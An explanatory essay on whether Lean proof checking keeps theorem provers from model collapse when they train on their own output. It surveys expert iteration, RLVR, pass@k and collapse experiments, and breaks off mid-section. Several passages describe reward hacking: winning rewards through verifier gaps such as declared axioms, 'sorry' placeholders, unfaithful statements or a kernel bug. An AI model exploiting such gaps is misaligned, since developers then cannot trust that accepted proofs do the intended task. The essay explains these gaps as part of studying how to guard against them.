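# Can machine-checked verification keep recursively generated training data from degrading?

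## Training on generated data and checking proofs by machine

Recursive training means training a model over several rounds on data generated by the model itself or an earlier version of it. Several research groups have reported that this makes models worse, an effect called model collapse. Theorem provers, which are models that write mathematical proofs, seem to be an exception. Some of the strongest learn mostly from proofs they wrote themselves, and they have kept improving. One difference is that a program checks every proof before a model trains on it. How much this difference explains depends on how the training and checking are done.

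### Language models and generated data

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the product of these probabilities along a text is the probability of the whole text:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it and repeats. The same prompt can thus yield different answers, and the training methods for provers rely on that variation.

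Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters so that a very large body of existing text becomes more probable. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller set that the developers choose. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and then fine-tuning it on some 300,000 human-written proof steps, about 5 million tokens. Fine-tuning makes the text in its set more probable, including any mistakes. Because probabilities must sum to one, whatever the set leaves out tends to become less probable. Both effects do little harm in a single round, but recursive training repeats them.

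Developers accept this risk mainly because people have not written enough of the text they need. Mathematicians have stated far more problems in ordinary language than in a form that a computer can check, and few people can write formal ones. For AlphaProof, Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about 1 million ordinary problems into roughly 80 million formal ones (such translation is called autoformalization) and left the prover to find the proofs. They also hoped to go beyond imitating human proofs. A model that only copies those proofs is unlikely to surpass them, but one that searches can find proofs that nobody has written down and learn from them.

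### Generate, check, retrain

The basic loop needs a model, a stock of problems and a verifier, which is anything that accepts or rejects a generated sample, whether a program, another model or a person. In its simplest form, expert iteration, it runs as follows:

1. The current model writes several attempts at each problem.
2. The verifier accepts or rejects each attempt.
3. The developers keep accepted attempts and throw the rest away.
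4. They fine-tune a model on what they kept.
5. The new model takes over at step 1.

*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) was an early application of the loop to Lean, the proof language described below. It used a model with 774 million parameters that wrote proofs one step at a time. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) applied the loop to whole proofs. An existing prover wrote 16 proofs for each statement, Lean checked them, and the developers kept one passing proof, chosen at random, for each statement that had any. They fine-tuned a base model on these proofs, used the resulting model to write the next batch, and repeated the process. Checking took 10 hours on 8,000 processors, while one training pass took about 12 hours on four graphics chips.

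In that recipe, the developers started from the same base model in every round and kept the proofs from earlier rounds. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) had already done both. Its training set for round i was S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ ∪ B, where Sᵢ is the set of successful proofs from round i and B is an existing set of formal mathematics. A bad round could dilute the earlier data but could not replace it. Expert iteration requires neither choice, so two projects that both report using the method may run quite different risks.

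The model writes every proof in the training data, and the verifier only accepts or rejects them. Suppose the model writes proof y for a given problem with probability π(y), and a fraction p of its attempts at that problem pass. The accepted proofs then follow the distribution π(y)/p, with zero probability for everything else, and fine-tuning on them moves the model towards that distribution. A problem the model never solves adds no training data.

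Reinforcement learning turns the filter into a score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check supplies the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets it out formally: a problem x comes from some collection, the model with parameters θ writes a response y, and the verifier returns a reward R(x, y) of 1 for acceptance or 0 for rejection. Training adjusts θ to maximize

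J(θ) = E[R(x, y)],

the average probability of acceptance. The paper also defines a separate quantity c(x, y), which is 1 when the response is in fact correct. That quantity does not occur in J. A response with R = 1 and c = 0 is a false acceptance, and it earns exactly as much as a real solution.

In *Leanabell-Prover*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Lean's verdicts to train a model. They sampled 32 proofs for each theorem and gave each proof a fixed reward if Lean accepted it and a fixed penalty if not. They then scored each proof by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If 8 of the 32 proofs pass, each of those scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in passing proofs more likely and those in failing proofs less likely. When all 32 proofs pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so the theorem contributes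 nothing to training in that round.

Failed attempts therefore contribute to training in this version of RLVR, while expert iteration discards them. In practice, the two methods overlap. AlphaProof's developers call their method reinforcement learning, but they filter out failed searches and train on successful ones. Their reward is −1 for each proof step rather than a plain pass or fail, which favours short proofs.

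A common alternative to automatic checking is to base rewards on people's preferences, usually as predicted by a second model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the two and finds automatic checks less noisy, but with two drawbacks. Passes may be rare, so the model has to explore a great deal before it learns anything, and the rewards "usually capture only a narrow notion of quality".

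### Counting successes with pass@k

Because a model's answers vary, any report of its score has to include the number of attempts it had. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which the verifier accepts at least one of k attempts. If each independent attempt at a problem passes with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

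Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, print three programming problems on which a single attempt by their model passed the tests with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives:

| Chance that one attempt passes | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
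| Average (pass@k) | 36% | 63% | 80% |

On the full set of 164 problems, the same model solved 28.8% with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Pass@k measures how reliably a model succeeds when k is small, and how many problems it can solve at all when k is large. Scores for small and large k can move in opposite directions. If further training raised the success rate on the middle problem from 0.17 to 0.6 and lowered it on the hardest from 0.005 to zero, pass@1 would rise from 36% to 50%, while pass@100 would fall from 80% to 67%.

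In practice p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) over the problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The expression is the chance that at least one of k samples picked at random from the 200 passes. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that an unbiased estimate exists only if n is at least k, so estimating pass@100 from ten samples requires further assumptions.

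### A theorem in Lean

A proof checker is a program that decides whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement. Most current provers use Lean for this, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. Mathlib, Lean's community library of checked mathematics, has more than 1.5 million lines, according to the Lean reference manual. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as more widely embraced than any earlier proof assistant.

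Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement that, for any propositions p and q, if "p and q" holds, then "q and p" holds. The assumption that "p and q" holds is named h. The second line is the proof, which pairs the right half of h, a proof of q, with the left half, a proof of p.

Lean can check proofs because it treats a statement as a type, in the sense that "integer" and "list" are types in programming. According to the Lean textbook, a proof is an object of that type, so verifying a proof means checking its type, which requires no judgement about the mathematics. If the proof had been ⟨h.left, h.right⟩, its first component would be a proof of p where a proof of q is required, and Lean would reject the file with a type error.

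People and models seldom write such objects directly. They use tactics, which Lean's programming guide describes as small programs that construct the evidence. In the theorem above, "by simp [h]" could replace the second line. The word "by" switches Lean to tactics, and "simp" calls a general simplifier, which here uses the assumption h. Tactics can be long, complex and buggy, but this does little harm. Lean first translates whatever they produce into a much simpler core language, a step called elaboration. It then passes the result to the kernel, the small part of Lean on which the correctness of every accepted proof depends. If a fault in a tactic produces a bad object, the kernel normally rejects it.

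The kernel is also software and can have bugs. The Lean (2026) release notes for 28 July report one, fixed in that release, through which a malicious program could make the official kernel accept any theorem. As a precaution, the Lean manual encourages independent re-implementations of the kernel so that their results can be compared, and Lean (2026) lists at least three besides the official one.

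### What the kernel certifies

Rewarding a model for a proof involves five things. The informal problem is the question in ordinary language, as an exam paper or textbook would print it. The formal statement is a translation of that problem into Lean. The model writes the proof, and the kernel checks it against the formal statement. The harness is the software around the kernel that submits the proof, reads the result and assigns the reward.

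The kernel checks only whether a proof establishes its formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examines five widely used sets of test problems for provers and finds mathematical certainty only at this step. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one, a property called faithfulness. If a translator writes "natural number" for "positive integer", the formal statement also covers zero, and the kernel will check proofs of that altered statement. It also does not check whether the original problem made sense or whether the harness counted the results properly. The Lean manual separates the question "does the theorem have a valid proof" from "what does the theorem statement mean", and only the first can be answered mechanically.

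The kernel's answer also depends on the axioms in force, which are the statements Lean accepts without proof. A file can declare new axioms, and if it declares the goal as one, the kernel will accept a one-line proof that cites it. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for proofs that an author means to finish later, and it too becomes an axiom internally. The harness has to catch these cases. AlphaProof's harness runs every finished proof through the standard Lean program again and confirms that it depends only on Lean's three usual axioms.

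Training a prover seems to require such care, even though mathematicians use Lean every day without it. The Lean manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which need protection only from ordinary mistakes, from malicious ones that exploit the system, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second category. That seems right for a prover in training, even if it has no intent to cheat, because training favours whatever proofs are accepted, for whatever reason.

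### Provers as an apparent exception

In the main phase of AlphaProof's training, which ran for about a million steps, 90% of the training examples came from proofs and disproofs the system had found itself and 10% from human proofs in Mathlib. Hubert and colleagues tracked its performance on three sets of problems kept out of training. The share solved rose on all three, and later versions needed much less search to reach a given score. Gains elsewhere have been smaller. Zhang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning had improved an earlier prover, DeepSeek-Prover-v1.5, by only 1.8%. Still, both systems improved, whereas the reports of model collapse would suggest decline.

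AlphaProof's checker probably helped by rejecting mistakes before they could build up. But AlphaProof also had a steady supply of human proofs and a stock of problems derived from a million questions in ordinary language, so its rising scores cannot show how much the checker contributed.

A proof checker protects against some failures of training on generated data better than others. It directly targets the accumulation of errors, in which a model learns from a false proof and then writes more like it. Variety can still shrink while every proof stays correct, because the kernel accepts repeated copies of the same argument. The problems themselves can also be worthless. Some systems include a conjecturer, a model that invents new statements for the prover to attempt, and the kernel accepts a correct proof whether the statement is interesting or pointless. Finally, training can drift towards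 an unintended target, because it raises the rate of acceptance, and an accepted proof may not be what people wanted if the formal statement is unfaithful to the intended problem or the harness has a gap. A model is reward hacking when it gains reward by exploiting what the verifier fails to check, without doing the intended task.

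## What gets worse when a model learns from its own output

Researchers use "model collapse" to mean several kinds of decline, and recursive training can cause one without the others. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, some of which conflict.

Several definitions of collapse concern error on real data that the model has not seen. Some researchers count any increase over a model trained only on real data as collapse. Others require a catastrophic increase, or one that grows without limit over successive rounds. Other definitions concern what the model generates. Rare cases can vanish, which leaves a model that handles common inputs but fails on unusual ones. Variance, the overall spread of the output, can shrink until all samples look nearly alike. The model can also blur distinct kinds of data together or produce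 samples that real data would never contain.

*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) defines collapse by how much a model gains from more data. Error normally falls predictably as the training set grows, a relation called a scaling law. When the set includes generated data, the gains can shrink or stop. One reason is that generated data can lack rare cases. If a generator never produces cases below a certain frequency, a larger generated set still lacks them, and the error on them remains.

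Whether a model counts as having collapsed can depend on the definition of collapse. In one experiment, researchers trained an image generator on a growing mixture of real and generated faces. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising. A prover's rising scores call for similar caution because they measure only one kind of error.

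### The experiment in Nature

Much of the concern about recursive training goes back to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). It distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variance.

The main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Shumailov and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the real text. They cut that text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. These continuations formed a new dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next model, and so on. One version used no real text after the first round, while the other mixed in a random 10% of the real text every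 round. They ran each version five times.

They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token of a text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34, and training on generated text then raised it. Schaeffer and colleagues read the curves in an earlier version of the paper as showing that perplexity rose, partly recovered, and levelled off between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. With 10% real text, the damage was minor.

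Later models produced more sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, but also more that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits.

The model was small, and the way it generated text probably contributed to the narrowing. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing tokens at random, so the first generated dataset was already narrower than the model's own distribution. They penalized repetition to check whether repeated phrases explained the decline, but this made later models worse and doubled the perplexity.

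Model collapse has been traced to three sources of error: each round trains on a finite sample, the model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and the training procedure is imperfect. The effect of finite samples alone is simple to calculate.

### Shrinking variance

Take a normal distribution with variance σ². Draw 100 samples, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 samples from that fit, and repeat, using only the latest samples each time. The usual way to fit is maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. For n samples x₁, …, xₙ with average x̄, it estimates the variance as

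s² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

This variance estimate is slightly too small on average, because the samples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. Its expected value is σ²(n − 1)/n. With n = 100, each round multiplies the expected variance by 0.99. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is about 37% of the original (0.99¹⁰⁰), and after 500 rounds it is less than 1%.

The mean also drifts, because each new average differs from the previous mean by a random amount and these differences accumulate. After 100 rounds, the expected squared distance from the original mean is about 63% of σ², exactly the amount by which the expected variance has fallen.

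A typical run does worse than these averages suggest. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a few runs with large factors pull the average up. In the median run, only about 13% of the variance remains after 100 rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging single runs, because developers of large language models cannot feasibly repeat the process many times and average the results.

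Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that two kinds of collapse still occur. The variance in a run tends to zero with probability one, and the expected squared distance between the fitted and original distributions grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the wandering mean causes this growth, not the lost spread.

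### Losing rare cases

Suppose the data fall into categories, and each new model copies the frequencies in its training sample. A category with a frequency of 1% is missing from a sample of 100 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, again about 37%. If it is missing, the next model gives it probability zero, so it never returns. The chance that it is lost within two rounds is about 53%. It may become more common for a while by luck, but eventually only one category survives, and the chance that it is this one is 1%.

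Larger samples slow this down greatly. The same case is missing from about one in 23,000 samples of 1,000. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) derives a general bound: if a symbol occurs λ times in the original data, the chance of losing it within k rounds is at most exp(−λ/k). For a word with 1,000 occurrences, the bound is about 0.005% over 100 rounds. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the expected time until only one category remains grows in proportion to the sample size. They conclude that with a dataset as large as the public web, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

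Provers are less well protected because they make few attempts at each problem. Goedel-Prover samples 16 proofs per statement, so an approach that the model takes 1% of the time is missing from 85% of batches. The model may still learn that approach from other problems.

Counting the examples in a rare category can also miss changes within it. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image generators for six rounds on small pictures of clothing, adding random disturbances to some of the generated data. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the final images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The disturbances had moved pictures of other items into the bag category and made the bags themselves vary more from their usual form.

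### A sampling fault that looks like collapse

These calculations suggest that large models should decline slowly, but some experiments produced repeated phrases within ten rounds. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced one rapid decline to the software that draws the random numbers.

Sampling a token uses random numbers, which are determined by a setting called the seed. In vLLM, a program for running language models, setting one seed for a whole batch gives every prompt the same random numbers at each step. These numbers favour certain tokens, and fine-tuning on the output makes those tokens more probable. If the next round uses the same seed, the same numbers favour those tokens again, and the program is even more likely to select them.

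Liu and Han trained eight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on their own output. In each round, a model continued 4,200 prompts, a filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those. They measured variety as the fraction of four-word sequences that are unique. For one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, that fraction fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds with a shared, repeated seed, but stayed above 0.99 when every prompt had its own seed.

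Separate seeds did not prevent all of the decline. Five of the eight models drifted slowly, and the other three became incoherent within three rounds, although nearly all the four-word sequences in those three models' output were still unique. By then, 93% of the samples from one of the three, Granite-3.3-2B, contained a long run of symbols. Text can therefore score high on variety even when its quality has collapsed.

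Liu and Han also found the shared-seed pattern in the code of one peer-reviewed study of model collapse. In part of the study's released data, three quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. It is unknown how many other reports of rapid collapse have this cause.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

The calculations so far discard all earlier data after each round. Keeping it changes the result, and linear regression shows why. Start with T real data points that have d input features and noisy labels with noise variance σ². Fit a linear model, use it to generate new labels with fresh noise, and fit again. Gerstgrasser and colleagues give the first model's expected test error as

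E₁ = σ²d/(T − d − 1).

If the new labels replace the old ones, each round adds an equal amount of error, and the total after n rounds is nE₁. If the new data join the old, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the training set. Its noise moves the fit by 1/n as much and contributes 1/n² as much squared error, so the total is

E₁(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < (π²/6)E₁ ≈ 1.645E₁.

A larger training set is only part of the reason. If developers discard the old data but generate enough new data to match the size of the accumulated set, the error is E₁(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which grows slowly but has no upper limit.

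| Test error relative to the first model | Round 4 | Round 10 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace old data | 4.00 | 10.00 | 100.00 |
| Replace, with a growing generated set | 2.08 | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| Keep all data | 1.42 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, prove that the same limit holds for a large family of statistical models when samples are large. In their terms, a model trained on the accumulated data always does at least as well as one trained on about 61% of the original real data. They also simulated a scheme that uses less compute by keeping all the data but training on a random selection of fixed size. Its error seemed to level off at a higher value, though it might still have been rising slowly after 100 rounds.

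Language models followed a similar pattern. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small ones from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data came from models. For a model with 9 million parameters, the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) started at 1.82. By the fourth round, it had risen to 2.39 when new stories replaced old ones, and to 2.18 when the generated set also grew. It fell to 1.74 when all the data was kept. This small improvement may have come from the extra training steps that came with a larger training set, rather than from anything new in the generated stories.

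Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, which favours the most probable tokens, sharply raised the fourth-round loss under replacement, to 5.82. With the data kept, the loss was only 1.75. Keeping all the data worked less well for images. A face generator's error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses became less common in its output.

The theoretical limit depends on errors being random and partly canceling. If the sampling method instead shifts every batch by the same amount b in the same direction, keeping all the data moves the average by b/2 in the second round, b/3 in the third and so on, and this sum has no upper limit. Keeping all the data therefore slows the drift caused by a systematic error but doesn't stop it. For a prover, an invalid argument repeated in every round would be such an error.

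Schaeffer and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that model output fully replaces earlier data for models trained on the web, because older web data remains available after each training run. They expect no catastrophic rise in error in that setting, but they do expect some loss of rare cases. Their conclusion does not necessarily apply to provers, whose developers choose which data to keep. Keeping human proofs and data from earlier rounds, as several projects did, gives some protection independent of the proof checker.

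### Adding fresh real data

Keeping old data limits the error, and adding fresh real data can remove it. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) revisits the normal distribution but keeps every sample. With 100 real samples to start and only generated ones added, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value, whereas it falls to 37% after 100 rounds if each round's data replaces the last. Even with every sample kept, the fitted distribution does not return to the true one, because the chance errors in the original sample remain.

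If every round also adds some new real samples, mixed with the generated ones and not labelled as real, any fixed share of real samples, however small, eventually brings the fit back to the true distribution. Even a share that shrinks towards zero can be enough, provided that each round's new real samples, measured as a fraction of the whole pool at that time, add up to infinity over all rounds.

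Convergence can be very slow when most of each batch is generated. Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the squared error of the mean if less than half of each batch is generated, but halving that error takes about 32 times as many rounds if 90% is generated. The rest of each batch must also be newly collected. AlphaProof's human proofs came from an existing library, so they resemble retained data more than new data.

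### Larger language models trained on their own text

Most of these experiments used small models. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested the open language model family OLMo-2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters. They could measure perplexity on OLMo-2's original training text because it is public.

In each round, the current model generated one billion tokens and then trained further on them. It started each text from an empty prompt or from 3 or 64 tokens of the original training text. The table gives the average score on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading after each of three rounds, with perplexity in brackets.

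| Model and prompt | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no prompt | 59.9 (11.04) | 59.5 (11.34) | 58.9 (11.65) | 58.6 (11.84) |
| 7B, 3 tokens | 59.9 (11.04) | 59.2 (11.64) | 58.7 (11.79) | 58.4 (11.99) |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 (11.04) | 59.8 (11.50) | 59.5 (11.79) | 59.0 (12.01) |
| 13B, no prompt | 65.3 (9.61) | 64.5 (9.32) | 64.2 (9.96) | 63.6 (10.24) |
| 13B, 3 tokens | 65.3 (9.61) | 64.6 (9.64) | 64.0 (9.86) | 63.1 (10.07) |
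| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 (9.61) | 64.0 (9.63) | 63.9 (9.88) | 63.6 (10.12) |

The average score fell in every round of all six settings. The total drop after three rounds was modest, between 0.9 and 2.2 points, and slightly larger for the larger model. Perplexity ended higher in every setting, although it first dropped for the 13B model without a prompt. Scores fell more on some tasks than on others. The 7B model without a prompt fell from 29.0 to 26.0 on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, but only from 59.8 to 59.4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

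These results give little indication of how bad the decline could become, because each model kept its weights from one round to the next and so retained much of what it had learned from real text. A model trained from scratch on generated text would start without that knowledge.

To test whether the extra training itself caused the decline, Nakamura and colleagues trained the original models with the same settings on one billion tokens of real text from the collection used in the second stage of OLMo-2's own training. The 7B model's average rose to 60.6, compared with 59.7 for generated text. The 13B model's average stayed at 65.3, compared with 64.5. Perplexity fell with real text and rose with generated text at both sizes. The generated text therefore seems responsible for most of the decline.

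Nakamura and colleagues suspected a loss of diversity. They converted the generated texts into numerical vectors that represent meaning, and defined diversity as one minus the average similarity between pairs. They found no consistent relationship between diversity and test scores. After three rounds, the 7B model with 64-token prompts had the lowest diversity of the three 7B settings but the highest score. Still, diversity and scores both fell from round to round within every setting, so a loss of diversity may have contributed to the lower scores.

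The paper puts more weight on quality. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared generated passages with passages from the original training text. When the 7B model generated text without a prompt, GPT-4o chose the original in 86% of pairs after one round and 98% after three.

They also tried to select better text automatically. The 7B model generated three billion tokens without a prompt, and the researchers split them into three equal parts by the model's own perplexity scores. One round of training on the low, middle and high parts gave average scores of 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, compared with 59.5 for unfiltered text and 59.9 for the original model. Training on the middle part therefore avoided the drop in the average but brought no improvement over the original model, and perplexity on the original training text was slightly worse than without filtering. This filter uses only the model's own probabilities,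 whereas an external verifier can reject text to which the model assigns a high probability.

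## What a verifier adds, in theory

A model can often write a correct answer without being able to tell which of its answers is correct. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) measured this gap in *Beyond Model Collapse* using a linear algebra problem. They trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on 200,000 solved examples. Its task was to read a 5 × 5 symmetric matrix and write out its five eigenvalues, numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. A prediction counted as correct at 1% tolerance if the errors in the five numbers added up to less than 1% of the numbers' total size.

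With a single attempt per matrix, the network was right 20.2% of the time. Beam search then produced 50 candidates for each matrix. At least one of the 50 was correct for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate the network rated most probable was correct for only 19.2%. At a tolerance of 0.5%, those two figures were 22.9% and 2.4%. Generating more candidates did not improve accuracy when the network's own probabilities were used to choose among them.

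A verifier that compares each candidate with the true eigenvalues can pick out the good ones for a model to train on. Its verdicts carry information that the network lacks. If one attempt in 200 is correct, learning that a particular attempt is correct gives log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the verdicts give no information.

### The average direction of training

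Suppose a model writes response y with probability π(y). Training on y moves the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(y), which raises the probability of y. Averaged over exact samples from the model itself, that direction is

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to one. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, use this identity to argue that self-training need not make a model overconfident. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, for five rounds on its own answers to 3,000 trivia questions. Their standard recipe trained twice on each answer and cut off improbable tokens during sampling, and the randomness of the model's output (its entropy) fell by 60% over four rounds. With one pass per answer and unrestricted sampling, the entropy stayed flat, though they ran that version only once.

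Chance errors from finite samples still accumulate, as in the shrinking normal distribution described earlier. But on average, unfiltered self-training doesn't push the model in any particular direction, so its answers don't tend to improve.

A filter supplies one. With R(y) as the verifier's reward of 1 or 0, the probability that a response passes is a = Σ π(y)R(y). The average direction over accepted samples is then

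(1/a) Σ π(y)R(y) ∇ log π(y) = ∇a / a = ∇ log a.

A small step of training on accepted samples therefore raises the acceptance probability on average. Expert iteration and RLVR differ in their details, but both push the model toward higher acceptance. Whether the model also gets better at the intended task depends on how closely acceptance follows correctness.

### A threshold for imperfect verifiers

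Feng and colleagues worked out how many mistakes a verifier can make in a simple case. The task is to sort inputs into two classes. A generator labels an unlimited supply of inputs and gets a fraction p of them wrong. The verifier keeps each correct label with probability φ and each wrong label with probability ψ, and a new classifier trains only on what the verifier keeps. The outcome depends on a threshold:

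p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

The new classifier matches the best possible one if p is below p*, but if p is above p*, it learns the exact opposite and is wrong everywhere.

The formula for p* comes from counting the labels that survive the filter. Correct survivors make up a share (1 − p)φ of everything generated, and wrong ones make up pψ. The correct ones are in the majority when (1 − p)φ > pψ, which rearranges to p < p*. With unlimited data, the majority determines what the classifier learns. Without a filter, φ and ψ are both 1, so p* is 50%. A verifier that keeps every correct label and 10% of the wrong ones raises p* to about 91%.

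A prover working on hard problems can fail far more often than 91% of the time. Suppose 99.5% of its attempts are wrong, and the verifier accepts every correct attempt (φ = 1) and 1% of the wrong ones (ψ = 0.01). The threshold p* is then about 99.0%, which is below the prover's error rate. Out of 10,000 attempts, all 50 correct ones pass, but so do about 100 of the 9,950 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the accepted samples are wrong.

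The same verifier would look excellent on easier problems:

| Share of all attempts that are wrong | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong among accepted, ψ = 0.01 | 1% | 8% | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| Wrong among accepted, ψ = 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| Wrong among accepted, ψ = 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When ψ is exactly zero, p* is 100% and difficulty no longer affects the purity of the training data. The prover in the example keeps 50 samples instead of 150, and all 50 are correct. Harder problems then take more computing time per accepted sample but add no errors. If ψ is even slightly above zero, most accepted samples will be wrong once the problems are hard enough.

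The fall from perfect to completely wrong happens because there are only two labels, so all wrong answers to a question are identical and can form a majority. Wrong proofs, by contrast, may have little in common, and a prover samples from its distribution instead of giving a single majority answer. If the next model reproduced the accepted mixture exactly, a third of its attempts would be correct, up from 0.5%. Crossing the threshold would do lasting harm only if the same wrong samples kept passing in later rounds.

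### Tests with noisy and mismatched verifiers

Feng and colleagues returned to the eigenvalue task to test verifiers of different quality. They kept every prediction within the 1% tolerance and a chosen share of the others, then trained new networks from scratch on what remained. Without a filter, a network trained on 10 million generated examples, 50 times the size of the generator's training set, still did worse than the generator. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. At 10 million examples, the new network overtook the generator once p* reached about 0.65, which means letting through slightly more than half of the wrong predictions. This tolerance for error may not carry over to proofs, because a proof with one invalid step may establish nothing, while eigenvalues that are off by 2% are still a useful example.

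The effect also depended on which model trained on the accepted data. In a further test at 2% tolerance, the researchers used rejection sampling to select a million of the generator's predictions. A new network trained on these from scratch reached 72.1% accuracy, but fine-tuning the generator itself on the same examples lowered its accuracy from about 66% to 61.8%. So filtering does not guarantee improvement when a model continues training on its own output. This gives some support to the practice, described earlier, of starting each round of expert iteration from the base model, though a small network doing arithmetic only loosely resembles a prover.

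A better model is not always a better verifier, either. For a second task, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on an eighth of a collection of news articles with professional summaries, then had it summarize every article in the training set. Of the several ways they tried to select from these summaries, the best was to compare each one with the human summary and keep the top eighth. A model trained on that eighth beat one trained on all the human summaries. They also tried keeping the summaries to which the newer Llama-3 assigned the highest probability. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the generator, but selecting this way worked about as well as picking at random. Selecting by the fine-tuned Llama-2's own probabilities worked better, and the model trained on those summaries surpassed the generator.

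The measured values of p* predicted this order. A verifier's usefulness depends on whether its errors coincide with the generator's, and Llama-3's preferences had little to do with which of Llama-2's summaries were good. Self-selection succeeded here, although in the eigenvalue experiment the network could not choose among its own answers. Feng and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the summarizer chose from a larger pool of articles than it had trained on, so the selected data contained new inputs even though every summary was its own.

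### Convergence to the verifier

The threshold describes one round. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied many rounds in linear regression, where each output is y = x·θ* plus noise and the aim is to estimate the unknown coefficients θ*. Their verifier has its own approximate idea of the coefficients, in the form of a centre θc and a radius r. It accepts a generated pair (x, y) if

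|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc,

where σc allows for noise. The distance between θc and θ* is the verifier's bias, and a smaller r makes it more selective. The model sees only the verdicts.

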